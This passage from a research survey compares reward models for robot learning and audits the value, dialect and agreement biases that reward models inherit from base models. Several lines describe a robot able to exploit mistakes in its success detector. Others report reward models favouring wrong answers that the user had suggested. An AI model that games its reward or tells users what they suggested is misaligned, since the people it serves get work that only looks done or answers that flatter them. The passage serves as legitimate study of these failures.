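Rewarding similarity to a sentence has the same weakness. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid never learned to cross its arms, and it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of trials. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect CLIP could not detect the difference.

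The background had a large effect in the same experiments. The humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of trials with the simulator's original, abstract colours and in 91% with more realistic ones. A partial remedy is to write a second sentence for the neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot", and to give more weight to the direction between the two sentences' features. This removes some features unrelated to kneeling, and it brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially with small models. A background can mislead a video model too. In VIPER's expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero, so the agent played erratically once the opponent scored a point. Covering the scoreboard during training made the agent more stable.

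Viewpoint matters because the encoder processes only what the camera shows. A fixed camera with a better view raised the humanoid's kneeling success from 91% to 100%. In the simulated kitchen, VIP's reward closely matched a hand-written one from at least one of three cameras on 8 of the 12 tasks, but from none of them on the other 4. Direct measurements of occlusion, where one object hides another, are harder to find. Rocamonde and colleagues moved their camera partly because the original one, which followed the robot, could make some poses impossible to judge. Compression can also make an object disappear, as when small versions of VIPER's video model lost the ball in the Atari game Breakout.

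Reversible actions are difficult for any reward based on a single frame, because a half-open fridge looks the same whether someone is opening or closing it. Rewarding the change in distance to the goal helps, since the same movement then gets opposite rewards for opposite goals. In example videos that contained both actions, LIV's rewards distinguished opening a fridge from closing it, though Ma and colleagues also found failures.

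A plain distance has no weights to fit, so an expert's labels can't correct any of these errors. A small added head could learn to ignore the arm from a few labelled frames in which the arm is in position but the block is not.

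## Vision-language reward models on robot benchmarks and real robots

Embedding distances such as VIP's can't exclude differences that don't matter for the task. A vision-language model processes the video together with the instruction, so it can in principle judge whether a cup is on the shelf regardless of the lighting. Some researchers use these models as they are, while others first train them on up to a million robot episodes. Both approaches need few or no target labels, but only results from the unchanged models show what general pretraining contributes.

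### Getting a score from a video

The simplest way to get a reward from a vision-language model is to ask whether the robot completed the task and convert the answer to 1 or 0. Asking for a progress score, say from 1 to 5, also separates a near miss from an attempt that never touched the object. The model can also compare two attempts. Instead of the written answer, researchers can use the probability the model gives to a word such as "True", which can change while the written answer stays the same. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, warns that scores from untrained models are not calibrated measures of progress and often need rescaling or careful prompting before an agent can use them.

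A comparison must be converted into a number before an agent can learn from it. In RL-VLM-F, which the survey also describes, a frozen vision-language model labels pairs to train a separate reward predictor, much as GPT-4o-mini did in RL-SaLLM-F. A small predictor saves time by avoiding most calls to the larger model. In *Large Reward Models*, comparing two frames took about 7 seconds, because the model first wrote out its reasoning, and a progress score took 0.36 seconds. One training run there lasted about 768,000 steps, with a new reward every ten steps. Answered one at a time, the comparisons would take about 150 hours and the progress scores about 8. However, a small predictor also learns any mistake that the larger model makes consistently.

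### How RoboReward gets its failures

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because people record them for robots to copy. A reward model trained only on successes could give everything the top score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore used successful demonstrations to create examples of failure and partial success. The researchers started from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, and took at most 1,200 from each of its datasets. Given a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, language models wrote other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly ("place pepper in the shelf") or not at all ("clean the pot on the stove"). The researchers also cut videos off early. Another model checked the resulting labels. The researchers then added real successes and failures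 from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' attempts.

On the five-point scale, 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small but insufficient change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means everything is right. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 scored episodes. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes with new task descriptions, after people had checked every label. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, for some of these models. All of them are from 2025 except RoboReward.

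| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, unchanged | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, unchanged | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training on robot data reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error by 0.23 on the Open X-Embodiment datasets but by only 0.08 on RoboArena. The same procedure generated the Open X-Embodiment failure examples for both training and testing, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to recognize constructed failures.

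The constructed failures were still essential. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on only RoboArena and the successful demonstrations, its overall error rose from 1.032 to 1.450, although its error on RoboArena was low, at 0.797. Training on robot data can therefore make a general model worse at judging other robots if all the failures in the data come from one kind of robot.

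The same model's error also varied between datasets. GPT-5's was 0.283 on one dataset from Austin and 1.366 on one from Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 on a pick-and-place dataset to 1.491 on a dataset of tasks without grasping. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on a dataset from a two-armed robot. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with a particular robot and camera. Its error on 50 labelled episodes from that robot would be a better guide. If individual errors have a standard deviation of about 1, the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough to distinguish 0.3 from 1.4.

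### What an error near one point means for training

If the five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, and guessing at random would give 1.6. An error of 0.9 would then be only a quarter lower than the error from ignoring the video and always answering 3.

The harm an error does depends on which episodes the model gets wrong. A model that gives every success a 4 instead of a 5, and every failure a 2 instead of a 1, has an error of 1, but an agent can still learn from it because successes score higher than failures. Now consider a robot that succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a model that scores every attempt correctly except for one failure in ten, which it scores as 5. The model's error is only 0.38, lower than that of any model in the table, but about two thirds of the episodes it scores as 5 are failures.

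In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of agents trained with it. But most of these reward models were checkpoints of one model, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. The correlation could be weaker across unrelated models. Li and colleagues did find a weaker correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N gains for their caption heads.

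They also trained a physical robot arm on two tasks absent from RoboReward's training data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Success labels from a person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly more useful than Gemini on the monkey task. With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward and human labels could be due to chance, although it was in the same direction on both tasks.

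The human labels did not take very long to collect here. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, so the person judged at least 86 episodes, which would take about an hour and a half at a minute each. RoboReward saves that time on every new task, but it first had to be trained on 45,072 scored episodes, so the saving becomes large only when many tasks share the model.

### The probability of "True"

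*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models without any reward training. The prompt contains the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the given task, and asks the model to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True". Scoring longer and longer portions of a video gives a progress curve.

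They tested this on ManiRewardBench, which has 130 tasks on four robot platforms. On 497 successful episodes from 113 of the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and time was 0.942 with an unchanged Qwen3-VL 8B. It was 0.316 with GVL, an earlier method in which the same model writes a progress percentage for each frame. Like the language models that Xie and colleagues probed, Qwen evidently computes more than its written answers include. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did better with written percentages on Open X-Embodiment (0.572 against 0.430). Gemini's interface adds chat formatting, and similar formatting also made the method work less well with open models.

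A reward that only tracked elapsed time would correlate perfectly with time on these episodes, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether the reward depended on the instruction. For 150 successful episodes, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, equivalent to probabilities of 19% and 0.6%. The reward does depend on the instruction, but it is not the chance of success, since a finished task gets a probability of only 19%.

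A version with additional prompts scored a successful episode above a failed one 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer, a model trained on robot data. The method used no labels for training, but labelled episodes still had some influence on the reward, because Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" after finding that it separated successful from failed episodes better than other words did.

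They then had a physical robot copy 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, giving more weight to moments when the reward rose. The robot earned 40.7 of 60 possible points, counting partial successes, compared with 28.7 when it copied without this weighting. Like VIP's test on a physical robot, this one was easy because every episode was a demonstration.

### Learning from failures by comparison

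Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) learns from more than a million episodes, many of them failures, on 21 types of robot. Its progress labels for successful demonstrations come from elapsed time, as in *Large Reward Models*. A failed attempt has no such label, but it is still worse than a successful one with the same instruction.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B both to score single videos and to compare pairs of them. They inserted a special token after each frame of one video and trained small networks to predict progress and success from the model's features at these tokens. They used another token, placed after a second video, to predict which video completes the task better. Both videos have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue. Other comparisons pair a video with one of a different task or with a rewound copy of itself. Training on comparisons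 changes the same weights that produce the progress scores, so it can improve those scores, which are normally all the robot receives as its reward.

The method needs no new preference labels, but somebody had to record the demonstrations and note which attempts failed. Liang and colleagues tested it in four applications, including reinforcement learning and failure detection. In the policy-training experiments, they report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

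*Large Reward Models* compares several reward models under the same conditions, on simulated tasks excluded from its own training data. The table gives success rates after reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Unchanged Qwen3-VL, progress number | 54.4% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Unchanged Qwen3-VL, completion question | 57.6% |
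| Large Reward Models, progress number | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

TOPReward had beaten Robometer on ManiRewardBench, but here the robot did worse after training with TOPReward than before. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which learned to score complete episodes but here had to supply rewards during them. Small differences between rows are weak evidence that one reward is better than another, because even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points and each row comes from a single training run.

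The best learned reward in this table had a high mean absolute error, 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.273 if the test frames were spread evenly over each episode, as the training frames were. The labels measure only elapsed time, so a model's predictions can differ from them and still detect useful progress.

Tests on physical robots give clearer results. The researchers collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with a progress model, and retrained the robot mainly on the high-scoring attempts. The table gives successes out of 60 trials.

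| Task | Before retraining | Unchanged Qwen3-VL | Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Opening a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

General pretraining was enough for the tissue task, but on the drawer task the unchanged model selected attempts that made the robot much worse. Training the model on robot videos and recordings of people and simulated robots prevented this and raised total successes from 114 to 157 out of 240.

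### Five demonstrations or a few hundred preferences

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses less data from the target robot. It freezes an image encoder and a text encoder, and trains a small network on their outputs to predict task progress. The training data are about 356,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment and about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's surroundings. To simulate failures, the method plays part of a demonstration backwards, so a robot picking up a cup seems to drop it. If a ten-frame video is rewound for three frames after frame six, the progress labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

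With ReWiND, a robot learns a new task from an instruction, with no further demonstrations. ReWiND performed twice as well as the alternatives in simulation and improved a physical two-armed robot's initial policies fivefold. During training, a person still told the system when the robot had succeeded, so the method replaces human judgments of partial progress but not success labels.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that scores from general vision-language models fluctuate too much to guide a robot step by step, and that trained reward models memorise how a scene looks. Their method, FLORA, learns from five demonstrations. Pretrained vision models locate the gripper, the object and the target, and track points on them in 3D. A language model writes programs that turn these positions into a progress value. A numerical search sets each program's thresholds and weights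 using three of the demonstrations, and the other two help to choose the best program.

If $R$ is a success signal and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the basic reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R + \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

As with the change in distance to a goal picture, the progress terms cancel over an episode except at its start and end. Adding them to $R$ doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the robot can't gain by hovering near the target. But the best behaviour still depends on $R$, so the robot can exploit any mistakes made by the detector that supplies it.

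After 20 minutes of training on a physical arm, FLORA succeeded in all 20 trials at both opening a box and inserting a peg. A version of ReWiND given the same demonstrations succeeded in 8 and 5 trials at that point, and caught up by 40 minutes. After an hour of learning to unscrew a light bulb, FLORA had 9 successes and ReWiND had none. Xu and colleagues then reused the box-opening reward with shifted positions, a new camera angle and different boxes. After 30 minutes of training in each case, FLORA succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 trials, while ReWiND succeeded in 10 in one case and at most 2 in the others.

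These results support tracking the objects when demonstrations are few, but they don't show that FLORA beats the largest reward models, because the experiments did not include RoboReward or Robometer. In an ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that used the same tracked points. The network learned how successful attempts unfold, and the correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99. But it was worse at recognising failures, and agreement with the correct ranking of good and bad attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

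Five demonstrations can show how to do a task but give little information about which flaws matter. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare attempts on separate criteria, such as speed, hygiene or the quality of each fold in a pair of shorts. An overall preference is hard to give when, for example, one robot plates toast with its fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. The reward model is a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and a frozen vision encoder. It takes the name of the criterion as part of its input, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar.

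The researchers collected 239 to 325 pairs for each of the four tasks, with several judgments per pair. For the toast task, 295 pairs gave 1,477 judgments on 41 differently worded criteria. The robot's policy then learned to act according to a requested score on each main criterion. Its average success rate was 75%, compared with 37% for copying demonstrations and successful attempts, and 34% for a policy trained on overall preferences. On most tasks there were about as many overall preferences as separate judgments, so the number of labels does not explain the gap between those two policies.

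Success also depends on how the policy uses the reward. In one simulated task, the full method succeeded 84% of the time, but only 18% when Torne and colleagues averaged the scores and used them to weight the training data. The simulated reward model learned from 70 pairs, judged on five criteria, without pretraining. It received exact object positions, so it didn't need to do most of the work that a pretrained vision model would do. On the physical robots, the researchers did not compare Qwen with a model trained from scratch, so it is unknown how many labels its pretraining saved.

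### Errors and recovery

A rewound video can look like a robot dropping a cup, but it can't show a gripper closing on nothing and the arm carrying on without the cup. Wang, Niu and colleagues recorded real mistakes of this kind for ReSTEP, the benchmark in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026). ReSTEP has 3,156 episodes of handling parcels and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake and recovers, and annotators marked the frames where each mistake occurs. The progress label falls during a mistake and then rises again.

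Their reward model, REMORA, predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If a picture could show either 20% or 80% progress, the average, 50%, is wrong either way. REMORA therefore picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this method gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the median of the same probabilities. On the parcel task, it made almost no difference, but only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake.

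Freezing the pretrained backbone gave a slightly lower error on parcels than fine-tuning it (0.0110 against 0.0115) and cut training time from 66 to 40 hours. Every version started from a model that had already learned to perform the same task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general pretraining.

REMORA's error on bottles was also slightly lower (0.033 against 0.035) than that of SARM, an earlier model trained on the same labels, but SARM ordered the frames better. Only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames show a mistake, so these averages are a poor measure of how well the models score mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not test RoboReward or Robometer, and did not train a robot with rewards from REMORA or SARM.

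### General pretraining or robot data?

The table separates what each reward model used beforehand from what it needs for a new task.

| Method | Robot data used beforehand | Needed for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | None for reward training | An instruction |
| RoboReward | 45,072 scored episodes | An instruction |
| Robometer | Over a million episodes | An instruction |
| Large Reward Models | Videos from 24 datasets, including some of people | An instruction |
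| ReWiND | About 356,000 episodes and 75 to 100 local demonstrations | An instruction and success labels during training |
| FLORA | None for reward training | Five demonstrations and a success signal |
| Freeform Preference Learning | None for reward training | About 240 to 325 compared pairs, with several judgments each |

General pretraining seems to account for much of the ability to recognise a finished task. In *Large Reward Models*, the unchanged Qwen model judged completion correctly 69.2% of the time, and the specialised one 69.4%. TOPReward's success detection results also support this. Robot data helped more with judging partial progress and unsuccessful attempts, which a robot makes constantly while it learns. The drawer task and RoboReward's constructed failures are the best evidence for this benefit.

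None of these experiments directly measured how many target labels either source saves. Researchers could measure this by recording the success labels a person gives while a robot learns, as in Lee and colleagues' two tasks. They could then train small heads on 10, 20, 40 and 80 of those labels, using features from the unchanged Qwen model, from RoboReward and from a vision encoder without pretraining, and test each head on the robot's later attempts.

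## Audits of reward models for values inherited from the base model

Ahrabian and colleagues improved reward model performance by 3% to 14% when they replaced the usual Llama base model with the best one of similar size. But a base model can also pass on preferences that benchmark scores don't reveal. Researchers have therefore started testing finished reward models on questions about values and comparing the results by base model.

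### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any response, including one that no language model would write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the scores gives each model's best and worst one-token answers with no sampling error.

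One audit covered ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six based on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. Three developers had released reward models based on both. In one such pair, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "freedom".

However, a ranking can exaggerate small differences. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36, "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would pick "freedom" over "LOVE" 53% of the time and over "love" 75% of the time. Writing "love" in capitals raised its score by 0.97, nearly as much as replacing it with "freedom".

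Across the ten models, base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar two rankings were. This figure is hard to interpret because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and were near the top of the leaderboard, while all the Llama-based models have 8 billion or fewer and ranked lower. Once Christian and colleagues controlled for leaderboard rank, base model explained little additional variation.

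The reward models also tended to give common English words higher scores. On the "greatest thing" prompt, this held for eight of the ten models, and for five after a correction for how positive the words are. Word frequency has no obvious bearing on whether an answer is good, so the base model's word probabilities may be affecting the reward.

### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the "love" and "freedom" observation statistically on the same ten reward models. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion words, which concern relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The 54 prompts were 27 ways of asking for the greatest or best thing and 27 ways of asking for the worst.

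When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the ranks were normally distributed, a randomly chosen Llama-based ranking would place agency words higher than a randomly chosen Gemma-based one about 61% of the time.

These preferences are relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

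On the prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did. Llama-based models therefore don't simply give agency words higher scores whatever the question. Results were less clear for a second word list, which covered five moral concerns. Words about care reversed in the same way, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between the models on both kinds of prompt. Those three differences may reflect how the models score the words themselves more than any judgment of what is good.

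### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should already show it. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as the next word. Both the original pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

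The next step was to express the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from a model $\pi_1$ and maximises a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best possible result is a model

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

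$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The formula works even if neither model came from the other. Researchers can therefore treat Llama as if someone had trained it from Gemma, and calculate the reward that would have produced it.

The plain ratio can be enormous for tokens that both models are very unlikely to produce, so Christian and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The table gives an example with invented probabilities and $\beta = 1$.

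| Answer | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| A stray piece of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The stray code ranks as the best answer under the plain log ratio, but it counts for very little after weighting. To check the weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score ranked those ten words highest.

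In a comparison of the real Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol, at −0.39. But Llama's seven highest tokens also included "Friend" and the fragment "Har", which could begin "harmony", another communion word, so single tokens don't fully capture the contrast.

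Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap always grew with the size of the Gemma model, and it grew with the size of the Llama model with one exception. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the gap was 0.89 for the smallest Gemma model, 1.45 for the middle one and 1.94 for the largest.

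Larger models don't necessarily have more extreme values, though, because the weighted score also rises with confidence. If Gemma's probability for "Love" in the invented example rose from 0.60 to 0.95 and its other probabilities shrank in proportion, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" would grow from 0.91 to 1.74, even though the ranking of the answers would stay the same. These comparisons are also between language models, and Christian and colleagues did not train reward models across the same range of sizes.

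### How many comparisons reduce the difference

Released reward models differ in their training data and settings as well as their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using LoRA with the same data and settings for both. Each training run made two passes over either 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback.

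The Skywork runs saved a checkpoint of each model every 1,000 steps (16,000 comparisons). The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next three, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raising its scores for communion words such as "families".

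The final gap was smaller in runs with more comparisons, and it took about 100,000 to close most of it. The choice of dataset made little difference. Two other results suggest that 100,000 isn't always enough:

- A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run, and it remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.
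- The released GRM models, which keep the base model's word-predicting layer during training, still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. Keeping that layer may preserve the base model's preferences, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

The controlled runs provide the strongest evidence that the base model causes the difference, because nothing else varied. They are less reliable for exact label counts, because Christian and colleagues report one run per setting and scored these models on a single prompt. The split in the original pretrained models makes pretraining a likely source of the difference, but all the runs started from instruction-tuned models, so human judgments used in that tuning at Google and Meta could have added to it.

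### Differences and errors

If two reward models trained on the same labels disagree, at most one of them can match the labellers exactly. Finding out which one does, if either, requires comparing both with a human standard.

Christian and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' rankings of Wikipedia topics with rankings from a website where about 12,500 visitors had judged the topics in pairs. Two reward models put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time on average, but a reward model's order matched the visitors' only about 65% of the time. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models placed it 320th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they also saw pictures. Still, the result suggests that reward models may share large errors, which comparing base models can't detect.

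Reward models based on the same family also differed widely. One Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" first, above "Unconditional love", and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The base model is thus only one of several influences on these rankings.

Two audits of opinions also fail to isolate the base model's influence. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Either similar pretraining text or similar preference data could explain this. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a left-leaning bias in released reward models, which was stronger in larger ones, and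 also in reward models they had trained on datasets about truthfulness.

### Politeness, dialect and agreement with users

The closest independent replication concerns language models instead of reward models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a person would say to someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five, and estimated from the answers how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms. These value weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset affected them, but Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did with every combination of dataset and algorithm.

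Evidence on dialect is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English, but did not separate out the base model's effect. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared several reward models that make it possible to partly separate this effect. Some belong to the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series, whose eight models were all trained on the same preference data. Malik and colleagues built two others, one on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and the other on its instruction-tuned version.

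Elle gave each reward model the same correct answer to a question written in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. In the table, a positive gap means a higher score for the Standard American version. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation makes models with different reward scales comparable.

| Reward model | Base model | Average gap | Gap in standard deviations |
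|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Both changes of base model reversed the gap. Starting from a different stage of the same Llama model made as much difference as switching between Llama and Qwen, so an inherited preference need not come from pretraining.

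These gaps may have little effect on an agent trained with an algorithm such as GRPO, because a gap that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying, because it changes which response gets the higher reward.

Elle also ran the one-word search on tokens that occur in only one of the dialects. The Qwen-based Skywork model scored isolated tokens from non-standard dialects higher by an average of 0.73, although it favoured Standard American English in full questions. The direction of the preference in full questions also varied by subject. The agency and communion results could therefore also change in longer responses. In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but they seem to have used only a Gemma-based model, so they could not test whether the difference from Llama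 persists in longer answers.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models favoured a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, using only questions that the model got right without the suggestion. The Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B did this 24% of the time, and the one based on Llama 3.1 8B did it 31% of the time. Malik and colleagues' reward model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, did it 58% of the time. The training recipe mattered much more than the base model. The results on confidence were more consistent with inheritance from the base model. The correlation between the level of confidence a reward model favoured and whether it knew the correct answer was 0.35 and 0.27 for the two Llama-based models, but 0.18 for the Qwen-based one.

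### What this implies for a few dozen labels

The smallest controlled run used 13,000 comparisons, at least 65 times as many labels as an expert can supply in an afternoon. Nobody has measured the gap between base models after training on only 20 or 200 labels. Since runs with fewer comparisons ended with a wider gap, a predictor trained on a few dozen broad comparisons probably keeps much of what it inherits. This is an extrapolation, and the result also depends on which inherited features the labels favour.

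The risk also depends on the task. Features about freedom or love are of little help in predicting whether a robot lifted a block. For a broad judgment, such as which piece of life advice is better, many features may fit a few dozen labels equally well. The size of the features can then determine which ones the predictor relies on, as in the gripper example.

Correcting a known preference may take far fewer than 100,000 labels, because most ordinary comparisons don't involve it. If one comparison in 1,000 offers a choice between an answer that stresses independence and one that stresses relationships, then 100,000 comparisons contain only about 100 relevant pairs, which an expert could label in an afternoon. To find such pairs, a developer could train a predictor on each of two base models, using the same labels, and ask the expert to label pairs of responses that the two predictors rank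 differently. This method would miss any bias the two base models share, and no one has tested how many labels it would take.

Fein and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's features over long answers and over shorter ones, took the difference between the averages, and removed that direction from the features. Using 293 prompts to find the direction, they reduced the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. The approach failed for agreement with users because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

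## Repeated pretraining runs and the errors that labels do not correct

Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, architecture, vocabulary and later tuning, and any of these could explain a difference between the reward models built on them. To isolate one cause, researchers have to repeat pretraining and change only that factor. The simplest thing to change is the random seed, the number that sets a network's initial weights and the order or selection of its training data.

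*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an early test with BERT, a 340-million-parameter language model. Copies that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining or fine-tuning varied widely in how much they relied on stereotypes as shortcuts. The paper's term for this is underspecification, which means that a training procedure reliably gives good results on familiar data, but behaviour on unfamiliar data depends partly on chance.

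### Twenty-five reward models from the same labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran this kind of test on reward models. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. All the runs drew on the same collection of web text, C4, but none was long enough to cover it, so the seed determined both a model's initial weights and which part of C4 it trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on the same labels with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

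One task used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and another used about 22,000 human comparisons of a chatbot's responses. For the third, the models learned from labels of whether one text follows from another, then scored whether summaries of news articles were consistent with the articles. The table gives average accuracy on held-out labels, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

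| Model size | Reddit summaries | Helpful responses | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

These accuracies would give a developer little reason to prefer any one of the 25 models over the others. But when two models from different pretrainings each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones 55% to 61% of the time on the two comparison tasks. Models from the same pretraining disagreed 31% to 45% of the time. Some of these disagreements are harmless, because the two responses may be about equally good.

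### How the models score each other's choices

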